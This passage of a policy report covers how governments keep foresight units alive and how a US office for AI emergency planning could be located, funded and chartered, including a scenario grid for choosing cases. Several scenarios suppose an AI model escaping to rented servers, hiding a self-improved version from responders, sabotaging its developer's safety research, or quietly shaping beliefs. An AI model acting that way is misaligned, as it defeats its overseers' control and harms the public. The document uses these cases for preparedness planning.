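The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. That could serve the statute's purpose of securing coordination, since a president can coordinate agencies through a council as well as through an office. But some work that needed coordination stalled. A 2025 executive order set deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for new guidelines on research that could create dangerous pathogens. A year later the guidelines had not appeared, and a former official blamed turnover among the people responsible. NOTUS relied largely on former officials, most of them unnamed, who may be inclined to defend the old arrangement, but the missed deadlines are easier to check than their opinions.

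In early July 2026, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo and several outbreaks in the United States, the White House put Sara Brenner, on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services, in charge of its pandemic office. She was the office's only official, although the National Security Council also gained a biosecurity specialist. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as the director. Late in 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appointed her acting commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*. It is unclear who runs the pandemic office now, or whether anyone works there.

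As the office emptied, the staff who had written the playbook passed it to the National Security Council. One former official believed that the current staff had taken it out but did not know how closely they were following it.

### Four units abroad

Singapore's scenario work began in its defence ministry and moved to the Prime Minister's Office in the 1990s. The Centre for Strategic Futures, founded within that office in 2009, now does part of this work. It looks for surprises that ordinary planning would miss and trains officials from other ministries in foresight methods. The centre has no statute of its own and draws its authority from its closeness to the prime minister and the head of the civil service.

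Finland has the most formal arrangement. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once each electoral term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee, which has 17 members from across the parties, prepares parliament's reply. This requires ministers to produce foresight and legislators to read it closely enough to answer. The committee is the only unit here that clearly passes the fourth test. However, the exchange is slow and concerns the direction of society over decades, so it would not by itself prepare anyone for an emergency that unfolds over a weekend.

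Policy Horizons Canada grew out of a policy research body the federal government created in 1996, and it has operated within the department for employment and social development. In 2024 it published *Disruptions on the Horizon*, which ranked 35 possible disruptions by likelihood and impact. The British futures team belongs to the Government Office for Science, which serves the government's chief scientific adviser. The team grew out of a foresight programme that began in 1994. Its products include a toolkit of methods for other departments, trend reports and a set of AI scenarios for 2030.

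All four units were operating in 2024. Counting their predecessors, the British and Canadian units had by then survived several changes of governing party. Singapore's had served under only one party, so its survival is weaker evidence of how a unit would fare after a hostile party took power.

### Survivors and casualties

| Unit | Legal basis | Own budget | Regular product | Duty to respond | Fate |
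|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972) | Statute, never repealed | Yes | Reports on request | No | Closed in 1995 |
| Office of Net Assessment (1973) | Agreement between two secretaries | At least money for outside research | Assessments for the defense secretary | No | Ordered to close in March 2025, with a promise to rebuild |
| Strategic Futures Group (*Global Trends* from 1997) | Internal unit | No sign of one | Report every four or five years | No | Eliminated in 2025 |
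| Pandemic office (2022) | Statute | Weak: its only official in July 2026 was on loan | Report every two years | No | Empty from mid-2025, one official from July 2026 |
| GAO's two units (2018 and 2019) | GAO's own | Part of GAO's | Technology assessments, foresight work | Only for formal recommendations | Surviving |
| Singapore's centre (2009) | Executive decision | Part of the Prime Minister's Office | Scenarios, training | No | At work in 2024 |
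| Finland's committee (1993) | Parliament's rules | Part of parliament's | Reply to a government report each term | Yes | At work in 2024 |
| Policy Horizons Canada (1996, under another name) | Executive decision | Part of a department's | Foresight reports | No | At work in 2024 |
| British futures team (1994, as a programme) | Executive decision | Part of the science office's | Toolkit, trend reports, scenarios | No | At work in 2024 |

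These cases are too few to establish what makes a unit survive. The three American losses of 2025 are closer to one event than to three, because they happened within months of each other under one administration that was cutting staff across the government. The foreign survivors work in parliamentary systems where senior civil servants mostly stay when ministers leave, which could explain their survival better than anything in the table. The list also leaves out obscure units that governments closed without anyone writing about them. The cases can still count against simple explanations, since one clear exception disproves a claim that some feature guarantees survival.

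**Legal form.** Many people who want permanent bodies first ask for a statute. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from a think tank allied with President Trump, argues that Congress should authorise two existing AI units in law to protect their missions from political turnover. The cases of the Office of Net Assessment and the Strategic Futures Group support this argument, because a single cabinet-level official could dissolve either one without asking Congress.

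But the two American units with their own statutes also lost their staff. Congress denied one funding, and the White House left the other, the pandemic office, without people. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports a similar case from May 2025, when Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees the testing of major weapons, which Congress requires the Pentagon to have. A statute therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit will survive, and in some systems it isn't necessary, since the units in Singapore, Canada and Britain lasted for years without a founding statute.

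A statute does seem to make it easier to revive an office. Because the OTA law is still in force, Congress could reopen the office by appropriating money and reappointing its board and advisory council. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final act left it out. Reviving the pandemic office in 2026 took one appointment and no legislation. The benefit for an AI office would be limited, because its specialists will have found other jobs even if the law keeps the post in existence.

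A foresight unit close to senior leaders has a better chance of affecting decisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser notes that the influence of Marshall's office often depended on the secretary's priorities and his relationship with the director. That dependence also made the office easy to close when a secretary wanted something different. The pandemic office was even closer to the country's leadership, inside the Executive Office of the President, and it had emptied within about six months of a new president taking office.

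Distance from political leaders has not reliably protected these units either. OTA answered to Congress rather than to the president, and Congress closed it. The director of national intelligence eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which sat two levels below her. The Canadian and British teams have lasted at some distance from the prime minister, and the Singaporean centre has lasted in a position close to one. Closeness probably determines how much influence a unit has while its patron is in office, and the unit's prospects after that depend on the next patron.

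**Usefulness to the current leadership** explains the cases best, but this explanation can easily become circular. If the only evidence that leaders found a unit useless is that they closed it, their opinion of the unit doesn't explain the closure. Evidence of that opinion has to come from before the decision or from a separate source.

Such evidence exists for some of the cases. Members of Congress had complained about OTA's timing and duplication for years before they voted to defund it. The intelligence council lost its long-range group but kept its role in the annual threat assessment. That assessment goes to Congress and covers present dangers, whereas *Global Trends* came out once per presidential term and described a future in which most of its readers would no longer be in office. The comparison is suggestive, but the dispute over the draft's contents would probably have ended the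 group even if it had published every year.

The pandemic office comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same president, under the same statute, left it empty in 2025 and staffed it again in July 2026. The difference was the number of outbreaks, and the White House said that Brenner was there to help respond to them. If leaders staff a preparedness office only when they feel the need for it, the staff will arrive after the emergency has begun, when they can help to coordinate but it is too late to write and rehearse the plan. An AI office could reduce this risk by doing work that officials want in quiet months, such as answering ministers' questions about new models or running short exercises for newly appointed staff. But such work could crowd out the unwelcome scenarios that justify having the office.

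## Where an AI foresight office would sit and what powers it would need

The designers of an AI foresight office must decide where it sits, what law it rests on, what developers must tell it, what secrets its staff may see, whom it hires, how much it spends, how freely it can criticise, and whether anyone must respond to its findings. These choices are worth considering separately, because Congress could give an office in the Commerce Department the right to brief the White House, or give a White House office its own budget. Proposals tend to settle several of them at once by picking a host agency and accepting whatever comes with it.

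### Five possible locations

Wasil and colleagues modeled their proposal on a White House office. Several later proposals build instead on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models and is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department.

| Location | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Power to summon agencies, and a short path to the president | Daily crises crowd out planning, and the staff leave with the president |
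| CAISI | Technical staff and working relations with developers | Little rank over other departments, and a second job of helping industry |
| Energy Department | National laboratories, classified computing and weapons expertise | Distance from the agencies that would handle most AI incidents, and AI projects of its own |
| Homeland Security | CISA's incident reports and FEMA's experience of exercises | A depleted CISA, and a habit of treating AI incidents as ordinary cyberattacks |
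| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Freedom to criticise any administration, and a duty on agencies to answer its recommendations | No part in the response, and slow reports |

Only the White House can settle a dispute between two cabinet secretaries, but its staff have to deal with all such disputes, which leaves them little time to write scenarios. Curi (2026), for example, wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Super Intelligence Force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

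CAISI's main asset is its staff. The America First Policy Institute counts 20 to 30 full-time employees, mostly computer scientists, engineers and machine learning experts, and notes that CAISI has agreements with developers including OpenAI and xAI. The institute wants Congress to make CAISI a hub of "strategic foresight", but the same plan would make it the industry's "front door" to government, where companies could bring requests for deregulation. Staff in that role would find it awkward to write a scenario in which a developer hides an incident and then ask that developer to play its own part in the exercise.

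The institute's other hub is the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio created in 2025 to anticipate and respond to adversaries' use of advanced technology as a weapon. It has diplomats, national security experts and close ties to the department's intelligence bureau. Those would help if a foreign state stole model weights, but much less if an American model escaped by itself.

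Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for the evaluation programme in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The department's laboratories already have classified computers. According to the America First Policy Institute, the department has also planned a large AI data centre with Nvidia and Oracle, so it has an interest in the industry's growth as well as its safety.

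The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the natural choice for people who distrust the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted GAO's technology team to study misinformation, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The study would have produced a technology assessment, which can inform budgets and laws but does not give officials practice in responding to an emergency.

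The foundation also points out that a 2019 GAO article called AI with broad reasoning abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks wrong, even though GAO had technically trained analysts. The error weakens the America First Policy Institute's claim that a small office of informed analysts could have predicted today's AI energy shortage years ahead by extending straight lines on graphs. Such an office may have been able to, but it is easier to know which line to extend after the fact. An office that writes scenarios can at least prepare for a development that its own forecasters consider unlikely.

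### A statute or an order

An executive order is fast because it does not need Congress's agreement, which is also its main weakness. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and it had adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

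A statute takes longer, and most bills fail. Supporters of AI legislation therefore often turn to the annual defence authorisation act, one of the few bills Congress treats as essential. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. But the armed services committees write the bill, so it is easiest to use it to create an office inside the Pentagon, which would not normally lead the response to a civilian emergency.

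Congress can also put a time limit on a statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo with figures from mid-2025, proposes a much larger CAISI, called CAISI+. Congress would initially authorise it for five years. GAO would assess its effectiveness after three years, the National Academies would examine its technical work, and the core functions would later become permanent. A time limit gives Congress a scheduled chance to correct a bad design. But opponents could also close the office by letting the statute expire, and a director in the fourth year may avoid scenarios that embarrass the people who vote on renewal.

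### What developers would have to tell it

Under the simplest arrangement, companies brief the office voluntarily because they expect something in return, such as threat intelligence or a good relationship. The America First Policy Institute proposes that CAISI collect confidential reports from developers on this basis. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) notes that existing voluntary commitments already face hurdles, and predicts that they will prove insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from openness. CNAS recommends that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails.

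The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to give the Energy Department detailed information about each system, including its data, weights and architecture, before deploying it. The department would look for signs that the system could escape control, serve as a weapon or threaten critical infrastructure. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency.

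The most detailed supportive account of the bill is *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The paper criticizes the bill for not requiring companies to disclose anything before they train a system or use it internally. This gap is important for emergency planning because the agent in the Medicare breach was an internal one.

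Compulsory access also creates a security risk for the government, because an office that holds the weights of the best models becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI+ to have a computing facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by nation states. The facility could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 top-end processors. The memo puts the cost of setting up CAISI+ at $155 million to $275 million.

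A foresight office can avoid most of that expense because it doesn't need to run the models. It needs to know whom to contact at the company on a weekend, how engineers would stop a model, what the company's internal agents can access, and what has nearly gone wrong. Companies may resist sharing even this information if the office can pass it to a regulator or prosecutor. Confidentiality would make them more candid, but the office could then learn of a breach and be unable to tell the victim. The rules could end confidentiality whenever someone outside the company is still at risk of harm.

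Security clearances raise a similar problem. Without them, staff cannot see intelligence about an attempt to steal weights, so they will have to guess when writing theft scenarios. But clearances take months to get, and cleared staff may then write scenarios that they cannot show to a cloud provider's engineers. The America First Policy Institute proposed an unclassified text with a classified annex for CAISI's quarterly report, and the same format would suit scenarios. The office would need a few cleared staff to write the annex, and the rest could start work at once.

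### Staff and money

Federal pay is a serious obstacle to hiring AI specialists. The America First Policy Institute puts the 2025 federal pay ceilings at $195,200 on the ordinary scale and $250,600 for executives, and median pay for software engineers in the industry above $500,000. Specialists who join the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

Agencies can already get around this by using direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs until 2028, borrowing staff from universities and non-profit organisations, or appointing outside experts for up to 130 days a year. The institute would add a special authority to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay. Borrowed and part-time staff cost less and know more, but some will return to companies whose possible failures they have been studying.

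A crisis would also require more specialists than any agency can keep on the payroll. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes seven crises that could plausibly occur in the next two to five years, including failures of military AI systems that cause unintended escalation. It finds that most of the relevant expertise is outside government, and that hiring typically takes months when help is needed within days. Its remedies include a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already hold clearances, and "zero-hour" contracts that agencies sign in advance and activate when they need help. A reserve costs little in years without a crisis, but its members may be working for a developer when an emergency begins there. The developer would need them too, and the government would have reason to doubt their neutrality.

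AI specialists are scarce, but a foresight office needs fewer of them than an evaluation centre does. Two or three can keep the scenarios technically sound. The rest of the staff can be emergency managers, lawyers and exercise designers, whom the government already employs at normal pay.

When the America First Policy Institute published its proposal, CAISI had received $30 million in total since its founding in 2024 and had no regular annual appropriation. Singapore had committed $39 million to its AI institute, Canada $36 million, and Britain more than $330 million. The America First Policy Institute proposes $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes $67 million to $155 million a year for CAISI+. Most of the money in both proposals would fund technical work. In the federation's breakdown, policy and strategy staff make up 10 to 15 per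 cent of the total. If that share applies to the 80 to 150 people the memo mentions, 8 to 22 of them would work on policy and strategy.

The federation suggests that a NIST foundation might supply extra money if Congress appropriates too little. Donations would be a poor way to fund a foresight office, because the most likely donors include AI companies and people who got rich from them.

### Who has to answer

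The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving the director of CAISI+ unusually strong powers. By statute, the director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council (NSC). The director could also submit assessments for the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of the NSC's committees of cabinet members or their deputies.

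Such powers suit a sudden warning, but the director must use them rarely, because cabinet members will send their assistants after two false alarms. The powers are less useful for ordinary exercise findings, such as an agency having no weekend number for a cloud provider, because nobody will convene the cabinet over them. Requiring the agency to reply in writing by a fixed date suits these findings better, although it can comply without changing anything.

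The other proposals rely on reporting. CNAS would create an interagency working group on AI and national security, led jointly by OSTP and the NSC, that would report regularly to Congress. The America First Policy Institute's quarterly report would go to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and congressional leaders. Neither proposal requires recipients to respond.

### What exists in December 2026

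Congress has created one body to look ahead at AI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the defence secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the committee's main obligations as quarterly meetings and a report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Lawfare describes the committee as a group of senior defence officials who are to forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress, develop policies to reduce risks, and plan for advanced systems such as AGI.

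The Defense Department's steering committee on artificial general intelligence is charged with forecasting and planning, but has no express duty to run exercises. It is unclear whether the committee has met. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as "top brass", which implies that they are senior officials who already have large jobs. They have the authority to act on a scenario but would need someone else to write it.

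Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would explicitly require the Pentagon to run AI scenario and tabletop exercises and write preparedness plans. The work would fall under the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, whose organisation the Pentagon has since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Whether the House adopted the amendment is uncertain. Even if it becomes law, it will cover only one department.

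Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with cyber defence. It directs agencies to design a voluntary system through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The NSA director decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The companies had argued that a longer period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the Treasury, and it cannot be read as creating compulsory licensing. It contains no instruction to write scenarios or run exercises.

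The Super Intelligence Force has the broadest remit. Its reported charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, and proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, which draws on a White House account of the first meeting, the task force will also develop a system for companies to give early warnings. None of these accounts mentions scenarios or exercises, but the task force's report to the president would be an obvious place to recommend them. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

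Two other bodies do related work but have no duty to plan for AI emergencies or run regular exercises. The 2025 AI Action Plan asked CAISI to help companies include AI in their incident response planning and to help revise CISA's response playbooks, but agencies need not follow a presidential plan once a president stops supporting it. In October 2026 the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, an enforcement body that coordinates criminal and civil cases about the misuse of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. CISA has run two AI tabletop exercises, but nothing in these laws, orders and plans requires it to run more.

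### A one-page charter for a small office

The following illustrative charter, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how the separate choices fit together in an office much smaller than CAISI+.

| Item | Provision |
|---|---|
| Task | Write scenarios of AI emergencies, run exercises on them, and check whether agencies correct what the exercises expose. The office does not test models, receive incident reports or direct a response. |
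| Location | Commerce Department, next to CAISI, with its own director |
| Legal basis | Statute, with a review by Congress after five years |
| Staff | 14: a director, four scenario writers, four exercise designers and evaluators, two people who follow up corrective actions, a lawyer, a liaison officer and an administrator |
| Budget | $6 million a year, in a separate budget line |
| Information | Confidential briefings from developers, CAISI's test results and classified threat reports, but no model weights |
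| Yearly products | Six new or revised scenarios; four tabletop exercises, one of them a repeat with different players; two unannounced checks of out-of-hours contacts; four short briefings; one public report with a classified annex |
| Reporting lines | To the commerce secretary on administration; directly to the NSC's committee of deputies and to Congress on findings |
| Duty to answer | Within 60 days, an agency names an owner and a deadline for each corrective action, or explains in writing why it refuses |
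| Outside check | GAO reviews the unfinished corrective actions every year |

The budget assumes $300,000 per employee for pay, benefits and office costs, or $4.2 million for all 14. The remaining $1.8 million pays for exercises, outside experts and a secure room. The total is less than a tenth of the lowest annual figure for CAISI+, mainly because the office has no valuable computers to protect from theft.

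The office would be kept separate from incident reporting so that its staff have time to write scenarios. There have been plenty of incidents in 2026, and if the office took reports, its scenario writers would be answering phones within a month. The drawback is that people who take reports learn a great deal about real emergencies, and the office's 14 staff would get that knowledge second-hand.

The charter's weakest provision is the one on information, because in its first year the office would depend on developers to share it voluntarily. A company with something to hide could send a lawyer to every exercise and reveal little. The office could list in its public report which companies took part and how senior their representatives were, which would probably put mild pressure on companies to cooperate.

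### Independence against access to decision-makers

A foresight office needs access to decision-makers to learn what worries them and to get them to attend exercises. It also needs the independence to choose scenarios they dislike and to tell others what went wrong. More of one usually means less of the other. A deputy secretary will think aloud in an exercise if mistakes are kept confidential. If the after-action report goes to Congress with names attached, the deputy will bring prepared remarks or send a junior colleague.

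The office can resolve part of the conflict by publishing the list of corrective actions and keeping the discussion private. Congress could then see, for example, that the government has no agreed procedure for cutting off a cloud customer, without learning which participants were embarrassed. The charter's reporting lines follow the same reasoning. The director has a right to brief the deputies but does not work for them, and the commerce secretary supervises the director but cannot withhold a finding.

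This protection is limited because the office would still be part of the executive branch. A president who dislikes its work could appoint a weak director or leave posts vacant, as happened at the pandemic office. The 60-day deadline would also have little effect if the White House did not care whether agencies met it.

No executive branch office is suited to handle a scenario about the use of AI to concentrate power, because in the most alarming version senior officials misuse the technology. White House staff could hardly write that scenario about their own employer, and a Commerce Department office would face nearly the same difficulty. GAO or an outside institute would have to do it, probably with former officials as players. The exercise would lose some realism, but a scenario about abuse of power can expose missing legal safeguards without much classified detail.

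### The case for no new body

Someone could accept all this and still think Washington has enough AI bodies. A duty officer deciding where to report a suspicious incident in December 2026 might have to consider CISA, CAISI, the NSA, the FBI, the Justice Department's task force, the Pentagon's steering committee and its Super Intelligence Office, the Bureau of Emerging Threats and the Super Intelligence Force. A foresight office would lengthen the list, and the officer would have to remember that it doesn't take reports.

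CNAS makes the best case for this view. Nearly everything it recommends would use existing organisations: CAISI as the interagency lead on AI risks, a working group of current officials, contingency plans that allow quicker policy decisions, regular tabletop exercises with companies and non-profit groups, and a way to learn from incidents. Much of that could start under a presidential order with modest new funding. Using existing organisations would also avoid competition for staff. CAISI has so few people that if it lost three to a new foresight office, the country would get better scenarios but weaker testing.

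Under this approach, however, the work would come second for everyone who does it. Members of a working group have agencies to run, and they can easily postpone planning for an event that may never happen. The agencies would also be assessing their own performance. If CISA designs an exercise, plays the main part and writes the after-action report, it has more reason to recommend better communication than to report that it responded slowly.

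Congress could deal with both problems without creating an office. It could require CISA or FEMA to run a fixed number of AI exercises each year, fund five staff dedicated to them, and have GAO check the corrective actions. That would cost perhaps a third of the charter's budget and could begin within months. It would work better for cyber emergencies, which CISA knows well, than for biological or diplomatic ones. If the same failures still recurred after two or three years of exercises, Congress would have much better evidence than it has today that the job needs a separate office.

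## Choosing scenarios and deriving what government must be able to do

A foresight office that can write only a few scenarios a year has to decide which ones are worth the work. Governments have two main methods. Most governments rank dangers by likelihood and impact, which produces a list of possible disasters. In capability-based planning, planners start from many different futures and work out what the government would have to be able to do in each. They then list the powers, people and equipment that would help in several of them.

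### How a national risk register ranks dangers

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of an internal government assessment. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They place it on a grid with five levels of likelihood, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. The July 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen ranks near the top, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent.

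This works reasonably well for floods, because engineers have decades of records and rivers change slowly, but it screens out many AI cases.

One reason is that officials estimate the chance of an accident over the next five years, but the chance of a malicious act over only two, because malicious threats can change quickly. They would presumably assess an accidental escape of model weights over five years and a theft of the same weights over two. A theft that planners expect in 2029 would therefore barely count in a 2026 assessment, even though it could take more than two years to pass a law on cloud providers and train people to use it. During a House of Lords debate on *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2023), a member of the committee that had studied the system complained that it rarely covered risks more than two years away.

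The likelihood floor probably matters less. Mengesha and colleagues report that the internal assessment leaves out risks assessed as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Over five years that comes to about 0.005 per cent, near the bottom of the register's lowest band, and they cite forecasts that put extreme AI risks well above the floor. The floor excludes an AI case only if officials judge it extremely unlikely. But they have no record of past escapes on which to base an estimate, and an official who cannot defend an estimate may find it easier to leave the case out.

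The register also separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which do their damage over years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to a question about adding loss of control to the next edition, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to adding it, but pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science department that includes loss-of-control scenarios. Officials who assess acute risks must also show how chronic ones make them worse, so the national register can cover a cyberattack that criminals speed up with AI. But an escaped model doesn't obviously fit there, because it is not a worse version of a familiar emergency.

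### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Britain's influenza plans did not fit COVID-19, which shows that ranking a risk highly is not enough. The National (2024) reported that the official inquiry found the government had failed the public by preparing for the wrong pandemic, although a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable". One peer told the House of Lords (2023) that official advice had said a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, when about 211,000 people had died by the time he spoke.

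NHS Providers (2024), which represents English hospital and ambulance trusts, lists five flaws that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in risk assessment. The first is too much reliance on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. Another is that planners concentrated on coping with the disease instead of preventing its spread. These two are probably connected, because a planner who assumes that everyone will catch the virus has little reason to prepare mass testing. The inquiry recommended that governments in the UK stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

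Someone planning for AI emergencies could easily repeat the mistake. A planner who takes loss of control seriously might write one scenario, in which a model escapes to rented servers, and build the whole plan around cloud providers. That plan would be of little use if the model stayed inside the company that built it and sabotaged the company's safety research.

Defenders of the register can reply that it was never meant to predict particular events. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes the risks as a representative selection that officials can use to plan for consequences many emergencies share. According to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, a House of Lords committee wanted to go further in 2021 and prepare for emergencies in general instead of forecasting separate risks. Hospital beds, stockpiles and emergency generators are useful whatever the cause.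 But floods and heatwaves don't require anyone to cut off a customer's rented servers, so general preparedness would not give government the power to do that.

Britain has also begun to check its capabilities directly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team challenged the results by looking for weaknesses. They think the assessment is currently the only way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI emergency. But the assessment still lacks a set of AI scenarios for working out what the country needs.

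### Fifteen American scenarios

The United States had such a set for other emergencies. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security published a Target Capabilities List, which it had derived from 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this choice of scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

If planners favour whatever helps in the most scenarios, the mix of scenarios can skew their choices. Twelve of the 15 scenarios are terrorist attacks, so a capability useful in every terrorist attack and nothing else would score 12, while one useful in everything except terrorism would score 3. The first would score four times as high even if the planners did not believe terrorism was four times as important.

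The set also became outdated. The scenarios date from the mid-2000s, when the attacks of September 2001 were still recent, and Mengesha and colleagues write that the attacks kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. To avoid both problems, a government needs an open rule for choosing scenarios and a fixed occasion for revising them.

### Sampling scenarios from a grid

Mengesha and colleagues, working in a research programme run by the British organisation Arcadia Impact, published such a rule for AI in August 2026. They begin with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI in biological attacks and AI in cyberattacks. For each class they choose three questions, which they call axes, each with two possible answers.

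| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI capability is concentrated or diffuse | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself repeatedly |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The actor is or is not authorised to use AI this way | AI acts alone or a person approves the key action |
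| AI and biology | Intended or not | Authorised or not | Concentrated or diffuse |
| AI and cyber | Intended or not | Concentrated or diffuse | AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three axes with two answers each give eight combinations, or cells, so the four classes have 32 cells. The researchers search published work for one scenario per cell. The paper counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so three or four cells are empty.

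In the running case, one company controls the model, the harm is tangible and the model has not improved itself. If a planner changes only the last condition, so that the model has improved itself, its next version may be better at hiding than the one responders are looking for. If the planner instead makes the harm intangible, a copy of the model might break nothing and quietly influence what people believe, in which case people may never call the government.

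The grid's main advantage is that it makes planners write cases they would not otherwise think of. Under concentration of power, for example, one cell combines an authorised user, no bad intent and a system that acts alone. Few planners would begin with this case, but a ministry could bring it about by automating its decisions to save money.

The grid doesn't remove bias. The authors acknowledge that another team could choose different axes and get different scenarios. When several scenarios fit one cell, they choose the most severe, which suits emergency planning but makes the library more severe overall than the events a government is likely to face. They claim that everyone can see these choices and argue about them, which was harder when officials picked 15 scenarios by hand.

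### Rating each capability

Each capability pairs a function with a target, so "contain × compute" means a government can cut an AI system off from the computers it runs on. The researchers want to rate all 65 pairs against every scenario. A rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then gives two scores from 1 to 3.

| Criterion | Question for the rater | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
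| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | 0 or 1 |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, for lack of a realistic substitute? | 0 or 1 |
| Effectiveness (E) | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 low, 2 significant, 3 severe |

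If a capability does not apply, the rater leaves the rest blank. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national emergency, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human survival.

The answers depend heavily on when the government acts. Raters therefore divide the scenario into points in time and look for the earliest one that passes three tests: the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know and agree that it should act, and the action can reach its target. In the running case, the government knows nothing on Friday, and on Saturday nobody knows where the copy is. "Contain × compute" can first pass all three tests on Sunday, when a provider traces the copy, so the rater scores it as a Sunday action.

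To rate deployability, the rater continues past that point to the last moment before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful. This allows the government as much time as possible to improvise the capability. If it still couldn't do so by then, it has to prepare the capability beforehand.

### Two decision rules on a small matrix

The ratings don't by themselves say what to buy. A government also needs a decision rule, which expresses what it cares about most. A cautious one might count only actions that cost money and effort and harm nobody else. Another might count only those that decide the outcome, or those that nothing else could replace. Mengesha and colleagues give formulas for two rules, both of which count scenarios:

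- No-regret score = the number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2
- Insurance score = the number of scenarios in which N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

The no-regret rule favours capabilities that help in many futures without doing severe harm, while the insurance rule favours those that are essential in the worst futures.

The following matrix covers three capabilities and five scenarios, and all its ratings are invented. Each cell lists N, E and X in that order, and a dash means the capability does not apply.

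| Capability | Escaped model (S = 2) | Stolen weights (S = 1) | Engineered pathogen (S = 2) | Attack on banks (S = 1) | Escaped model that improves itself (S = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
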